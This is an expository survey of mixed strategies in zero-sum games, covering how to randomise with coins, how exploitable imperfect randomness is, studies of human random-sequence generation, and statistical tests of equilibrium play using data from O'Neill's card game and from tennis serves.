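The opponent in this argument knows how the player turns tosses into choices and can search an enormous list. Real opponents have to find the pattern themselves, and they may look in the wrong place. Suppose a matcher repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. A win with heads means the mismatcher played heads, and a loss with heads means the mismatcher played tails, so the matcher always copies the mismatcher's last choice. If the mismatcher is tossing a coin, the matcher's choices are the same tosses one round late. Studying the matcher's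 choices alone would then reveal no pattern, but a mismatcher who noticed the copying would know every choice in advance.

Takahashi, Izuma and colleagues (2015), in *The Anterior Insula Tracks Behavioral Entropy during an Interpersonal Competitive Game*, allowed for this when they measured how people play in a brain scanner. They calculated the entropy of each person's choices in six ways: without any history, given the person's own last choice or last two, given the opponent's last choice or last two, and given the last choices of both. They kept the lowest of the six values. A player who copies the opponent's last choice would score close to zero, even with nearly a full bit of entropy in their overall totals.

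The 17 participants were more random when they believed they were playing a person than when they believed they were playing a computer, and less random in blocks where they won more often. In fact, they played the same program in every round. It chose its side after seeing the participant's choice, to produce a winning rate of 40, 50 or 60 per cent, so a predictable pattern could not have lowered anyone's winning rate. Each block also lasted only 20 rounds, or about five for each combination of two previous choices. Coin tosses often look patterned in a sample that small, so the scores are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how much a player would lose.

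### Games in which even odds are a mistake

Maximum entropy is the right aim in matching pennies because a correct guess is worth the same on either side. In other games, a player should make the opponent indifferent, which may require uneven odds. In the tennis game of Walker and Wooders, the receiver in equilibrium overplays left two-thirds of the time, a mixture with an entropy of 0.92 bits. A receiver who overplayed each side half the time would raise the entropy to one bit and be harder to predict, but the server could then win 68.5 per cent of points instead of 65.

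In such a game, a player's loss depends on how far their mixture is from the equilibrium mixture. A receiver who plays left five-sixths of the time is as far from the equilibrium of two-thirds as one who plays even odds. The five-sixths mixture has an entropy of 0.65 bits, and the server can win 69 per cent of points against it. The two receivers' mixtures differ by more than a third of a bit in entropy, but the shares of points they concede differ by only half a percentage point.

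Matching pennies with a prize of 97 pennies for two heads is a more extreme case. In equilibrium the matcher plays tails 49 times out of 50, so the entropy of the matcher's choice is only 0.14 bits. The mismatcher can predict tails with 98 per cent accuracy and still cannot profit. Always playing heads wins a penny 49 times out of 50 and loses 97 pennies once, an average loss of 0.96 pennies per round. Always playing tails has the same average loss.

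In a two-by-two game without a saddle point, the row player should play even odds only when the two columns of the payoff matrix have the same sum, because only then do even odds leave the column player indifferent. Likewise, the column player should play even odds only when the two rows have the same sum. In all of these games, each player's choices should be independent of earlier play, because an opponent can exploit a mixture that shifts with it.

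Too little randomness is a weakness in any zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires mixing. Hubáček and colleagues show that a player whose entropy is a fixed fraction below what equilibrium play needs will concede a fixed amount per round to a best-responding opponent. A player with enough entropy can still be exploited, as the receiver who plays even odds is.

### Safety against exploitation

In matching pennies, a player who uses even odds loses nothing on average against any opponent, but also gains nothing, even against one who plays heads every time. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same is true of the equilibrium strategy in any symmetric zero-sum game where that strategy gives every action a positive probability.

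Equilibrium play can make a gain in games where an opponent can make an outright blunder. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, describes it as a perfect defence that can win if the opponent makes mistakes. In a version of matching pennies with a third action that gives the other player two pennies, someone who tosses a coin between heads and tails gains an average of 0.2 pennies a round from an opponent who uses that action a tenth of the time. Ordinary matching pennies has no such action, so someone who tosses a fair coin gains nothing on average, however badly the opponent plays.

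In a contest with many entrants, a player who doesn't exploit weak opponents falls behind those who do. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, reran a tournament of programs that play rock, paper, scissors, with 1,000 rounds between each pair. The program that chose at random came 20th out of 25, because it roughly broke even with everyone while its rivals took points from the weaker programs. People can also exploit predictable opponents. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had 40 people play the same game against a program that followed a fixed rule in 70 per cent of rounds. They won 49 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent against a program with no pattern. A random player would have won about a third of the rounds against either program.

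If the mismatcher plays heads 60 per cent of the time, a matcher who always plays heads gains 0.2 units per round on average. But that matcher is completely predictable, and could lose a whole unit per round if the mismatcher catches on. A matcher who plays heads only 60 per cent of the time gains 0.04 and risks 0.2, so the possible loss is still five times the gain. If the mismatcher will either carry on as before or fully anticipate the change, the matcher should depart from even odds only when the chance of the mismatcher carrying on is above five in six.

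The danger is greatest for a player whose method of exploiting others is predictable. McCracken and Bowling give the example of fictitious play, which counts the opponent's past choices and plays the best response to their frequencies. An opponent who knows the method can keep the same count, work out the next choice and beat it.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe safe exploitation as taking advantage of weak play while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. This is impossible in ordinary matching pennies, because a plan that departs from even odds at any point no longer guarantees that value. It is possible in games with outright blunders, where a player can risk what the opponent has already lost through them.

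But a player can limit the risk. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the value of the game. In matching pennies, a 0.1-safe player must choose heads with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. After every round, their algorithm raises ε if exploiting the opponent has been working and lowers it if not. It also adds a small allowance that shrinks over time. With allowances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the expected loss over 1,000 rounds of matching pennies is at most about 7.5 units. When they added the algorithm to the 24 pattern-seeking programs in the tournament, 15 scored significantly higher and none significantly lower.

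Müller and colleagues describe a stronger guarantee. An ordinary learning algorithm can lose an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but its winnings against an opponent with a fixed weakness grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A cautious version starts by playing almost entirely the equilibrium mixture and doubles the weight on the learning algorithm each time another strategy appears able to win more than that mixture. Its expected loss stays below a fixed amount however long the game lasts, and its winnings against a fixed weakness still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Earlier researchers had achieved this for players who learn what each of their actions would have earned, as players of matching pennies do. Müller and colleagues extended it to players who see only their own payoff.

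In larger games, a player can exploit an opponent while becoming proportionally less exploitable than in matching pennies. In Li and Huang's study of small poker games, the program calculates the exploitability of each new strategy before playing it and rejects any that exceeds a set limit. Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a compromise strategy captured 46 per cent of the gain from a full best response with only 6 per cent of its exploitability. In matching pennies, a strategy that captures 46 per cent of the gain always has 46 per cent of the exploitability.

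## Producing random choices, with and without a device

The equilibrium gives the odds, but a player still has to turn them into choices. To play a mixed strategy, a player fixes the probabilities, makes a new random draw in secret for every round, and plays whatever the draw selects.

### What goes wrong when a player skips a step

To randomize correctly, a player needs specific probabilities, not just a rough intention. The server in the tennis game should serve left with probability 8/15. If a server means to go left "slightly more often than right" but does so three times in four, an alert receiver can cut the server's share of points from 65 per cent to 61.8. The player must also decide what each result stands for before tossing a coin, because deciding that heads means left after seeing heads is the same as choosing left.

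A player has to hide the result of the draw, though not the odds, until the opponent has chosen. In matching pennies, a player whose toss is seen loses one unit per round, while a player who chooses one side 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 units per round to an opponent who exploits the bias.

Drawing afresh means not reusing old results. A list of tosses written in advance is safe if it stays hidden and covers the whole game, but a player who starts the list again gives the opponent a chance to recognise it. Dealing shuffled cards without putting them back is also unsafe. If a player shuffles 50 red and 50 black cards and deals one per round to choose heads or tails, an opponent who always bets on the colour with more cards left will, on average, be right about 56 times in 100 and win about 11.6 pennies. The unexploitable program in Sundvall and Dyson's experiment drew this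 way, from 30 instances each of rock, paper and scissors over 90 rounds. This kept the totals equal, but anyone who kept count would have known the last choice for certain.

Players may be tempted to skip the last step because both actions earn the same on average in equilibrium, so ignoring a single draw does not lower their expected payoff. But ignoring draws in a pattern can make them predictable. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin but refuses to make the same choice four times in a row. Half of the player's choices are still heads, but one round in seven follows three identical choices, and an opponent who has noticed the habit can predict the choice in those rounds. Against that opponent, the player loses an average of 1/7 of a unit, or about 0.14, per round.

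### Getting the right odds from a coin

To choose left with probability 8/15 using a fair coin, the server tosses it four times, which gives sixteen equally likely results. Eight of them mean left, seven mean right, and the remaining one means tossing four more times. A choice takes 64/15, or about 4.3, tosses on average. If the server counted the sixteenth result as right instead of repeating, left and right would be equally likely, and the server could guarantee only 64 per cent of points.

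The server could save tosses by stopping at the first head. A head on the first toss means left, a head on the second, third or fourth means right, and after four tails the server starts again. This takes two tosses on average. But a receiver who can count the tosses will know that a server who stops after one is serving left. The server can avoid this by always completing all four tosses.

The same method works for any fraction. When two heads pay three pennies, the matcher needs to play heads with probability one-third. Two tosses of a coin have four equally likely results, so the matcher can assign one to heads and two to tails, and toss twice again if the fourth comes up.

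If the coin is biased, a method that von Neumann published in 1951 restores even odds, and the player doesn't need to know the bias. The player tosses the coin twice. Heads followed by tails means heads, tails followed by heads means tails, and after two equal results the player starts again. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, each unequal pair has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the two choices are equally likely. A pair is usable 48 per cent of the time, so a choice takes 2/0.48, or about 4.2, tosses on average. With a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, it takes about 11.

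The method requires independent tosses with a constant bias. A device that strictly alternated between heads and tails would produce the same unequal pair every time, so the method would always give the same choice. Players' own choices usually depend somewhat on their earlier ones, so they cannot rely on the method to correct their habits.

### How many random bits a long game needs

The player with only 90 tosses for a hundred rounds is one case of a general result. A player with fewer than *n*(1 − γ) tosses, or random bits, for *n* rounds loses at least γ per round on average to a suitable opponent, where γ is between 0 and 1. Budinich and Fortnow used this result to work out whether two players could reach an equilibrium with fewer than *n* bits each.

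Suppose the two players have *n*(1 − γ₁) and *n*(1 − γ₂) random bits. In a Nash equilibrium, each must earn at least as much as they could by exploiting the other's shortage, so the first player's average payoff is at least γ₂ and the second's is at least γ₁. The payoffs add up to zero, so there is no Nash equilibrium if either γ₁ or γ₂ is greater than zero.

The players can still come close. In a γ-Nash equilibrium, neither can gain more than γ per round on average by changing strategy. Budinich and Fortnow prove that the *n*-round game has such an equilibrium if and only if both players have *n*(1 − γ) random coins, assuming for simplicity that their supplies are equal. To show that this many coins is enough, they have both players toss one each round until none are left. For the remaining rounds, one player always plays heads and the other alternates. Each breaks even, and could gain at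 most γ per round on average by exploiting the other's pattern. If each has 90 coins for a hundred rounds, γ is 0.1.

These results assume the opponent has unlimited computing power. Against a player with 90 tosses, the exploiting strategy starts from a list of about 10²⁷ sequences, which no real opponent could search one by one. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also study players with polynomial computing power, whose computations can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Such players can use a pseudorandom number generator, which expands a short random seed into a much longer sequence. If the generator is cryptographic, no opponent with polynomial computing power can distinguish its output from coin tosses, or predict the next bit appreciably better than chance.

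The theorem for these players concerns one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For any δ > 0 and *k* > 0, and for all sufficiently large *n*, the game has an *n*⁻ᵏ-Nash equilibrium that uses only *n*^δ random coins if and only if one-way functions exist. With δ = 1/2, a million rounds would take a thousand coins, provided a million is large enough, but the theorem gives no threshold for *n*. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of modern cryptography relies on them.

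A player with more computing time than the opponent can manage with even fewer random bits. Suppose one player's strategies are circuits (fixed arrangements of logical operations) with at most *n*ᵏ operations and *n*^δ random bits. The other player may use any polynomial amount of computing but has only *M* log *n* random bits. The game then has an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0 and all sufficiently large *n*, as long as *k* > 2 + *c*δ and *M* > *Ck*, where *c* and *C* are constants that depend on the generators. This theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and that some function computable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size.

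An infinitely repeated game can need only finitely many coin tosses if later rounds count for less. Suppose each round is worth δ times the one before, where δ is now the discount factor, and let ε now be the limit on a player's total gain by changing strategy. An ε-Nash equilibrium exists with *n* random bits whenever *n* exceeds log(ε(1 − δ))/log δ. If each round is worth 1 per cent less than the last, 459 tosses ensure that neither player can gain more than a penny over the whole game.

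Many experiments use the Mersenne Twister, the generator in Python's standard random module. It is not cryptographic, so an opponent who recorded enough of its output could calculate the rest, but this is beyond human players. People have difficulty choosing at random, and a program that draws from such a generator avoids this problem. Language models have the same difficulty when they choose without a generator, and training them as assistants makes it worse, according to *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025).

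### People asked to be random

Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments in which adults tried to produce a random series without feedback. Most found that people alternated too often, so their sequences had too many runs (unbroken strings of one choice) and too few long ones. The runs test counts runs to check for serial independence. Only Ross (1955) considered the subjects good at the task. Ross had asked them to stamp an X or an O on cards, and Wagenaar suspected that it was easier to keep using the same stamp than to pick up the other, and that this had cancelled out the usual tendency to alternate.

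The experiments' results agreed on little else. The number of alternatives ranged from 2 to 26, the number of choices requested from 20 to 2,520 and the number of subjects from 2 to 124, and no two experiments differed in only one respect. One found that people's choices became more random when they had to choose faster, and another found the opposite. Wagenaar also pointed out that randomness is much easier to disprove than to prove, because a single pattern is enough to disprove it.

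It was also unclear whether people have a mistaken idea of randomness or only have trouble producing it. To separate the two, some researchers asked people to pick out the random series from a set. Two reported that people could do this, but one gave no data and the other used nonrandom series that were too easy to spot. Three others, including Wagenaar, found that people generally could not, and tended to choose series with too many alternations.

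*Not That Bad After All* (1992) argues that people alternate too often because they try to produce typical sequences, and that they understand randomness better than researchers had believed. Someone who tries to balance heads and tails over a short stretch will switch too often, and more so the shorter the stretch. In four-toss sequences with exactly two heads, two-thirds of the steps from one toss to the next are switches, and in ten-toss sequences with five heads, 56 per cent are, compared with half among all sequences. The study estimated the length of the stretch each person used and found that it was highly correlated with age, in line with changes in short-term memory.

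*The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series* found that showing people their earlier choices did not make their sequences more random overall, but did delay the decline in randomness that comes with fatigue. This suggests that memory is not the main obstacle to producing random choices.

Many games require players to choose their options with unequal probabilities, and people seem better at getting the proportions right than at keeping each choice independent of earlier ones. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked people to name random heights of British men or women, once as they occur in the population and once with all heights equally likely. Most participants' sequences were closer to a bell curve when imitating real heights, though several produced a bell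 curve both times. Only 1.5 per cent of their choices repeated the previous one, compared with 4.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the same answers. When people chose among syllables they had just learned, the figures were 4 and 15 per cent.

Castillo and colleagues suggest that people generate each item by moving a short distance from the last one, often in the same direction. In *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, Angelike and Musch (2025) add a tendency to favour numbers that have not come up for a long time, as gamblers do when they believe a number is "due".

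### Whether competition makes people more random

Critics of the early experiments objected that the task was artificial, that the instructions could encourage particular errors, and that participants were neither rewarded for being random nor told whether they were succeeding. The psychologists Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu proposed using zero-sum games instead, in which players have a reason to be unpredictable without being told to be.

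*Generating Random Sequences For You*, by Yuan and Tessler, describes an experiment that Rapoport and Budescu published in 1992. In one condition, pairs of people played 150 rounds of matching pennies. In another, the pairs wrote down all 150 choices in advance, and the experimenters matched the lists round by round to find the winners. In the third, people tried to imitate 150 tosses of a fair coin, with no opponent. The table shows the average gap between how often each short sequence of choices occurred and how often a fair coin would produce it.

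| Length of sequence | Frequency with a fair coin | Gap when imitating a coin | Gap when choosing in advance | Gap when playing round by round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0435 | 0.0043 | 0.0150 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0273 | 0.0135 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0174 | 0.0159 | 0.0087 |

Players in the live game chose much more randomly than people imitating a coin. The gaps for pairs of choices imply that people imitating a coin switched sides at most 59 per cent of the time on average, and players in the live game at most 53 per cent. An opponent who bet on a switch every time would have gained at most 0.17 per round from the average coin imitator and at most 0.06 from the average live player.

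Lists of choices written in advance look almost perfectly random when counted in pairs, but not in longer sequences. They contained too much strict alternation and too many cases of four identical choices in a row, and these opposite errors nearly cancel out in the count of pairs. Yuan and Tessler's explanation is that people avoided random-looking sequences because they expected their opponents to predict them.

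Group averages can hide individual habits in games too. The 40 participants in Sundvall and Dyson's study looked close to random as a group when they played the unexploitable program. But only 9 of them in one block, and 11 in another with different stakes, showed no significant tendency to repeat or change their choice after a win, loss or draw.

Discussing each choice with a partner brings players closer to the equilibrium proportions but does not make their choices independent of earlier rounds. Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, had students in Tokyo play O'Neill's four-action game, either alone or in teams of two, with 18 pairs of opponents in each condition. Over the 132 rounds analysed, the teams came closer to the equilibrium frequencies than the individuals did, and won equally often with each action. Choices were serially correlated in both conditions.

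Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation*, tested whether the benefit of competition lasts. Students produced 200 random choices of rock, paper or scissors, played 200 rounds against a program that looked for patterns in their play, and then produced another 200 random choices. The researchers told some students that the program would try to predict their moves and that they had to be as random as possible to win. After exclusions, 48 students had received this warning and 51 had not.

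The measure of randomness was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a compression algorithm can shorten a sequence by reusing earlier passages. Both groups scored higher during the game than before or after it, and the warning made no significant difference. The students kept making longer runs after the game, but their overall scores fell.

The students remained predictable during the game. They started with 100 points, gained or lost one with each win or loss, and finished with averages of 76 without the warning and 79 with it. Random players would have averaged about 100. Only 7 of the 99 students beat the program. Wong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the students' play was statistically indistinguishable from a computer's pseudorandom choices. They compared each group's average with the range that covers 95 per cent of single pseudorandom sequences, which is too wide because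 averages of about 50 such sequences would vary much less.

A human opponent might also push people towards randomness by punishing one habit after another. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, had nine people play rock, paper, scissors against one another, with three matches of 300 rounds for each of the 36 pairings. When people played a computer that chose at random, the highest Lempel–Ziv score was 84. Only 6 of the 216 sequences people produced against one another scored higher, and the highest of these was 86. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the highest score in a set also depends on how many sequences the set contains.

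Kim and colleagues then looked at what happened when one player chose the move that beats the opponent's most common recent move. Players did this about 34 per cent of the time, barely more than the one-third expected by chance. The opponent's choices tended to become slightly more varied afterwards, but across all rounds the link was about as strong when the researchers shifted one player's sequence in time so that the two players' moves no longer lined up. The real matches showed a clearly stronger link only when the opponent had recently been favouring some moves over others. Even then, the associated rise in entropy was about 0.014 bits, compared with a maximum entropy of 1.58 bits for a three-way choice.

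## How to test whether play matches the equilibrium

Entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity can rank players by how random their choices look, but a statistical test of whether someone plays the equilibrium needs a definite prediction. The prediction for matching pennies is less definite than it seems, because a player whose opponent plays even odds gains nothing by doing the same. Game theorists have explained the equilibrium mixture in several ways, and these explanations lead to different predictions about a single player.

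### What a mixed strategy predicts

In the oldest explanation, von Neumann's, a player randomises deliberately so that the opponent cannot predict their choices. This explanation predicts that every individual plays each action in the equilibrium proportion and makes each choice independently of earlier ones.

John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that nobody needs to randomise. Suppose that in each round both players have a small private preference for heads or tails, worth up to a tenth of a penny and equally likely to favour either side. The matcher then has a strict reason to play the preferred side, and the mismatcher, who cannot see the preference, faces heads half the time. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, play with such private payoffs approaches the mixed equilibrium as the private differences shrink. If the preferences change independently from round to round, each player's choices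 look exactly like coin tosses. If they stay the same, each player sticks to one side, and only the totals across many players match the equilibrium.

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995) treated the mixture as a belief, so that the probability of one half describes what the mismatcher expects of the matcher, who may have a definite plan. They proved that in a two-player game, if each player knows the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other expects, those expectations form a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not directly restrict how often anyone plays heads. A matcher could follow the odd and even digits of an old telephone number and still be consistent with it, provided the mismatcher did not know this and thought heads and tails equally likely.

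If the mixture instead describes a population in which each person sticks to one side, it predicts the overall shares of heads and tails, but not that any individual will play unpredictably.

Only two accounts of mixed equilibrium predict that each person will play randomly. In one, players randomize to conceal their choices. In the other, Harsanyi's, each player's choice depends on private differences in payoffs, which must change each round. Researchers usually test this stricter prediction because most experiments pair the same two people for many rounds, which lets a player exploit an opponent's fixed habit.

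### O'Neill's card game

The best-known data for such tests come from a card game that Barry O'Neill published in 1987. Each player holds an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show one card at the same time. Player 1 wins if both show jokers or if they show two different number cards, with the ace counting as a number. Otherwise, Player 2 wins. O'Neill had each of 25 pairs play 105 rounds together and paid the winner of each round a nickel.

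The three number cards are interchangeable, so the game reduces to a two-by-two choice between the joker and a number card picked at random. Player 1 always wins when both choose the joker, wins two times in three when both choose a number card, and never wins otherwise. The entries are therefore 1, 0, 0 and 2/3, and *D* is 5/3. Both players should choose the joker with probability (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2, and player 1 should win 40 per cent of rounds.

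These uneven odds make the test better. In matching pennies, someone who splits choices evenly out of habit matches the equilibrium proportions without strategic thought. In O'Neill's game, the same habit would produce the joker only a quarter of the time.

The pooled choices came close to the prediction, as Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022), in *Using Big Data and Machine Learning to Uncover How Players Choose Mixed Strategies*, show in their summary of O'Neill's data:

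| Card | Equilibrium | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | 0.200 | 0.221 | 0.226 |
| Two | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| Three | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| Joker | 0.400 | 0.362 | 0.426 |

Player 1 won 41 per cent of rounds. The results in the table appear to fit the theory, except that players chose aces slightly more often than predicted, which led some later experimenters to replace the cards with colours.

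### Testing the proportions

The simplest test asks whether a player chose an action about as often as the equilibrium requires. If the equilibrium probability is *p*₀ and the choices are independent, the number of times *k* that the action comes up in *n* rounds has a binomial distribution, with mean *np*₀. The standardised difference is

*z* = (*k* − *np*₀)/√(*np*₀(1 − *p*₀)).

Under equilibrium play, *z* lies beyond ±1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. For short sequences, it is better to add up the exact binomial probabilities. Both methods give a p-value, the probability that equilibrium play would produce a departure at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally reject equilibrium play when the p-value is below 0.05.

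In equilibrium, each player in O'Neill's experiment would show about 42 jokers in 105 rounds, with a standard deviation of 5. The exact test does not reject equilibrium play for counts from 32 to 52. Of the 50 players, 14 fall outside that range, compared with about two expected by chance. Their individual counts, given by Walker and Wooders, run from 17 to 76.

Pooling the players' choices hides nearly all of these departures from equilibrium. The 50 players together showed 2,068 jokers, less than one standard deviation below the 2,100 that the equilibrium predicts. But those in the role of player 1 showed 101 too few (*z* = −4.0) and those in the role of player 2 showed 69 too many (*z* = 2.7), so most of the discrepancy cancels when the roles are combined. Within each role, players who overplayed the joker also offset players who underplayed it.

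Pooling results across players can reverse a comparison between groups. In Okano's experiment with O'Neill's game, teams were closer to the equilibrium proportions than individuals when each team and individual was examined separately, but the individuals' pooled results fitted better. A test of the frequencies of the 16 card combinations gave a p-value of 0.38 for individuals and 0.06 for teams.

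The binomial test also rarely detects people who switch too much. Someone who switches between heads and tails 60 per cent of the time produces more even totals than a coin would. Over a long sequence, the standard deviation of the number of heads is about 18 per cent smaller than for coin tosses. The test then rejects the player less than 2 per cent of the time, so they are more likely to pass than a fair coin even though they are more predictable.

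Comparing the first and second halves of a sequence can show whether players balance their choices over many rounds. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, made this comparison for professional footballers playing a laboratory game. Players who had chosen an action often in one half tended to choose it less in the other, so their overall frequencies were closer to the equilibrium than their frequencies in either half.

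### Testing the win rates

In equilibrium, every action that a player uses wins equally often on average. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be a player's win rates with two actions chosen *n*₁ and *n*₂ times, and let *w* be the overall win rate. Pearson's test uses the statistic

*Q* = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)²/[*w*(1 − *w*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

If the true win rates are equal and the sequence is long, *Q* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. *Q* then exceeds 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time.

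A player's test mainly checks the *opponent's* mixture, because that mixture makes the player's actions equally good. In the fourth of O'Neill's pairs, player 1 won 29 of 35 rounds with the joker but only 15 of 70 with number cards, so player 1's *Q* is 36.2. The cause was player 2, who showed the joker 76 times instead of about 42, so a reader could easily blame the wrong person. Player 2 strayed furthest from the equilibrium of all 50 people but passed with a *Q* of only 1.6, because player 1 showed the joker a third of the time, fairly close to the equilibrium.

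Player 1 would have won 76 rounds instead of 44 by showing the joker every time, if player 2 had played the same way. Unequal win rates are a sign that one player departed from equilibrium and the other did not fully exploit it.

Walker and Wooders applied the test to all 50 players and rejected equal win rates for 10 of them at the 5 per cent level. They would have expected 2.5 rejections if the theory were true. The test needs only the player's choices and the results, so it is especially useful in sport, where a researcher can see where the server aimed and who won the point, but not which way the receiver leaned or what the payoffs were.

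### Testing independence

The runs test checks for patterns by counting runs, or unbroken strings of one choice. A sequence with *n*₁ choices of one action and *n*₂ of the other, *n* in total, should have on average

1 + 2*n*₁*n*₂/*n*

runs if every order is equally likely. The variance is 2*n*₁*n*₂(2*n*₁*n*₂ − *n*)/[*n*²(*n* − 1)].

One of O'Neill's players showed 52 jokers and 53 number cards. The expected number of runs is 53.5, with a standard deviation of 5.1, but this player produced 79 by switching between the joker and the number cards at 78 of 104 opportunities. Another player, who showed 47 jokers, produced only 34 runs when about 53 were expected.

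For exact probabilities, one counts orderings. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. When *r* is even, the probability of exactly *r* runs is

2 C(*n*₁ − 1, *r*/2 − 1) C(*n*₂ − 1, *r*/2 − 1)/C(*n*, *n*₁).

The two factors in the numerator count the ways of dividing each action's choices into *r*/2 runs, and the factor of 2 is there because either action can come first. The formula for an odd number of runs is similar, except that one action has one more run than the other. Three heads and three tails can be ordered in 20 ways, and only the two that strictly alternate have six runs, so the probability of six runs is 0.1.

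The runs test takes as given how many times the player chose each action, so a biased but independent player passes. Walker and Wooders rejected independence for 15 of O'Neill's 50 players, 13 of whom had too many runs and two too few.

Even this result understates the patterns, because the runs test counted only switches between the joker and the number cards. Hirasawa and his co-authors collected a much larger set of results from the same game, with a king in place of the joker. People in the role of player 1 played a king 34.8 per cent of the time on average, and only slightly less often, 32.7 per cent, after a king. They played an ace 23.8 per cent of the time on average but 18.3 per cent after an ace, and the drops for twos and threes were about as large. Most of the reluctance to repeat involved particular number cards, which a runs test on the joker cannot detect.

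The runs test also uses only one player's choices, so it can miss a matcher who copies the mismatcher's last choice. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the matcher's choices after the mismatcher plays heads with those after the mismatcher plays tails. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, found serial correlation in O'Neill's data and also found that several players' choices depended significantly on the opponent's past moves. Play did not move closer to the equilibrium as the players gained experience.

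Brown and Rosenthal infer that the players did not believe their opponents were playing the equilibrium. This is plausible, because a player gains nothing by studying an opponent whose choices are independent equilibrium draws. But reacting to that opponent's past moves doesn't lower the player's expected payoff either, so the players may have reacted only out of habit.

These tests also cannot distinguish a player who aims at the equilibrium but randomises badly from one who aims at something else. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, addressed this by eliciting the mixtures that players of O'Neill's game intended to use. The intended mixtures also differed from the equilibrium, so poor randomising cannot fully explain why play departs from it.

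### Judging all the players together

With 50 players, a few will fail an individual test by chance, so a researcher needs a joint test of whether all of them play the equilibrium. One method adds up the players' *Q* statistics. If each player's win rates are equal, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which averages 50 and exceeds 67.5 only 5 per cent of the time. For O'Neill's players the sum is 167.7, and the probability of a total that high would be about one in 80 trillion if each player's win rates were equal.

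A few players can account for much of a sum like this. Three players contribute 77 of the 167.7, but the failure does not depend on them. Without them the total is still 91 on 47 degrees of freedom, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 64.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the p-values instead. If the theory is true, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5 per cent of them below 0.05, half below 0.5, and so on. For *N* players, the statistic is

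*K* = √*N* × (the largest gap between the observed and expected shares),

and values above about 1.36 are significant at the 5 per cent level. In O'Neill's data the largest gap comes at 0.14. Nineteen of the 50 p-values for equal win rates are at or below that point, where an even spread would put seven. *K* is 1.70, with a p-value of 0.006.

This test can also detect a fit that is too good. If players deliberately balance their totals, many p-values from the binomial test will be close to 1. A researcher who only checks whether the summed statistic is too high would miss this.

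The p-values for the independence test need an adjustment because the number of runs is a whole number, so its cumulative probability rises in steps. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability of *r* runs or fewer. For each player, Walker and Wooders drew a random number between *F*(*r* − 1) and *F*(*r*), where *r* was that player's number of runs. If the choices are independent, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For O'Neill's players, *K* was 2.50, with a p-value of 0.000007.

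### Why many short sequences mislead the standard test

Walker and Wooders used ordinary Pearson p-values for win rates, without the same adjustment. Gauriot and colleagues show that these p-values work with a few dozen sequences but fail badly with thousands.

They use coin tosses to illustrate the problem. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads exactly 50 times in 8 per cent of cases, and the Pearson test of fairness then gives a p-value of 1. Evenly spread p-values would almost never equal exactly 1. The distribution of p-values for fair coins therefore differs from an even spread by about 0.08 at that point, however many coins there are. *K* multiplies this gap by the square root of the number of coins. The result is a harmless 0.5 with 40 coins, but it reaches 1.36 with about 300, and with several thousand the test is certain to reject the hypothesis that all the coins are fair.

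The tests rely on approximations that improve as each sequence gets longer, but adding more sequences makes a false rejection more likely. Gauriot and colleagues had about 7,000 sequences of men's first serves, averaging about 31 serves each. They repeatedly simulated 7,000 sequences of 30 serves in which both directions had the same chance of winning. At the 5 per cent level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on Pearson p-values wrongly rejected equal winning chances every time, and the test based on the sum of the *Q* statistics did so 65 per cent of the time.

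Their remedy starts from Fisher's exact test. Suppose a server wins *s* points out of *n*, having served left *n*₁ times and right *n*₂ times. If direction makes no difference to the chance of winning, the *s* wins are equally likely to fall on any *s* of the serves. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall on serves to the left is

C(*n*₁, *k*) C(*n*₂, *s* − *k*)/C(*n*, *s*).

The researcher then uses the random draw that Walker and Wooders used for runs. Let *F*(*k*) be the probability of *k* or fewer wins on the left. The researcher draws a number *t* at random between *F*(*k* − 1) and *F*(*k*), and rejects equal win rates if *t* is at most 0.025 or at least 0.975.

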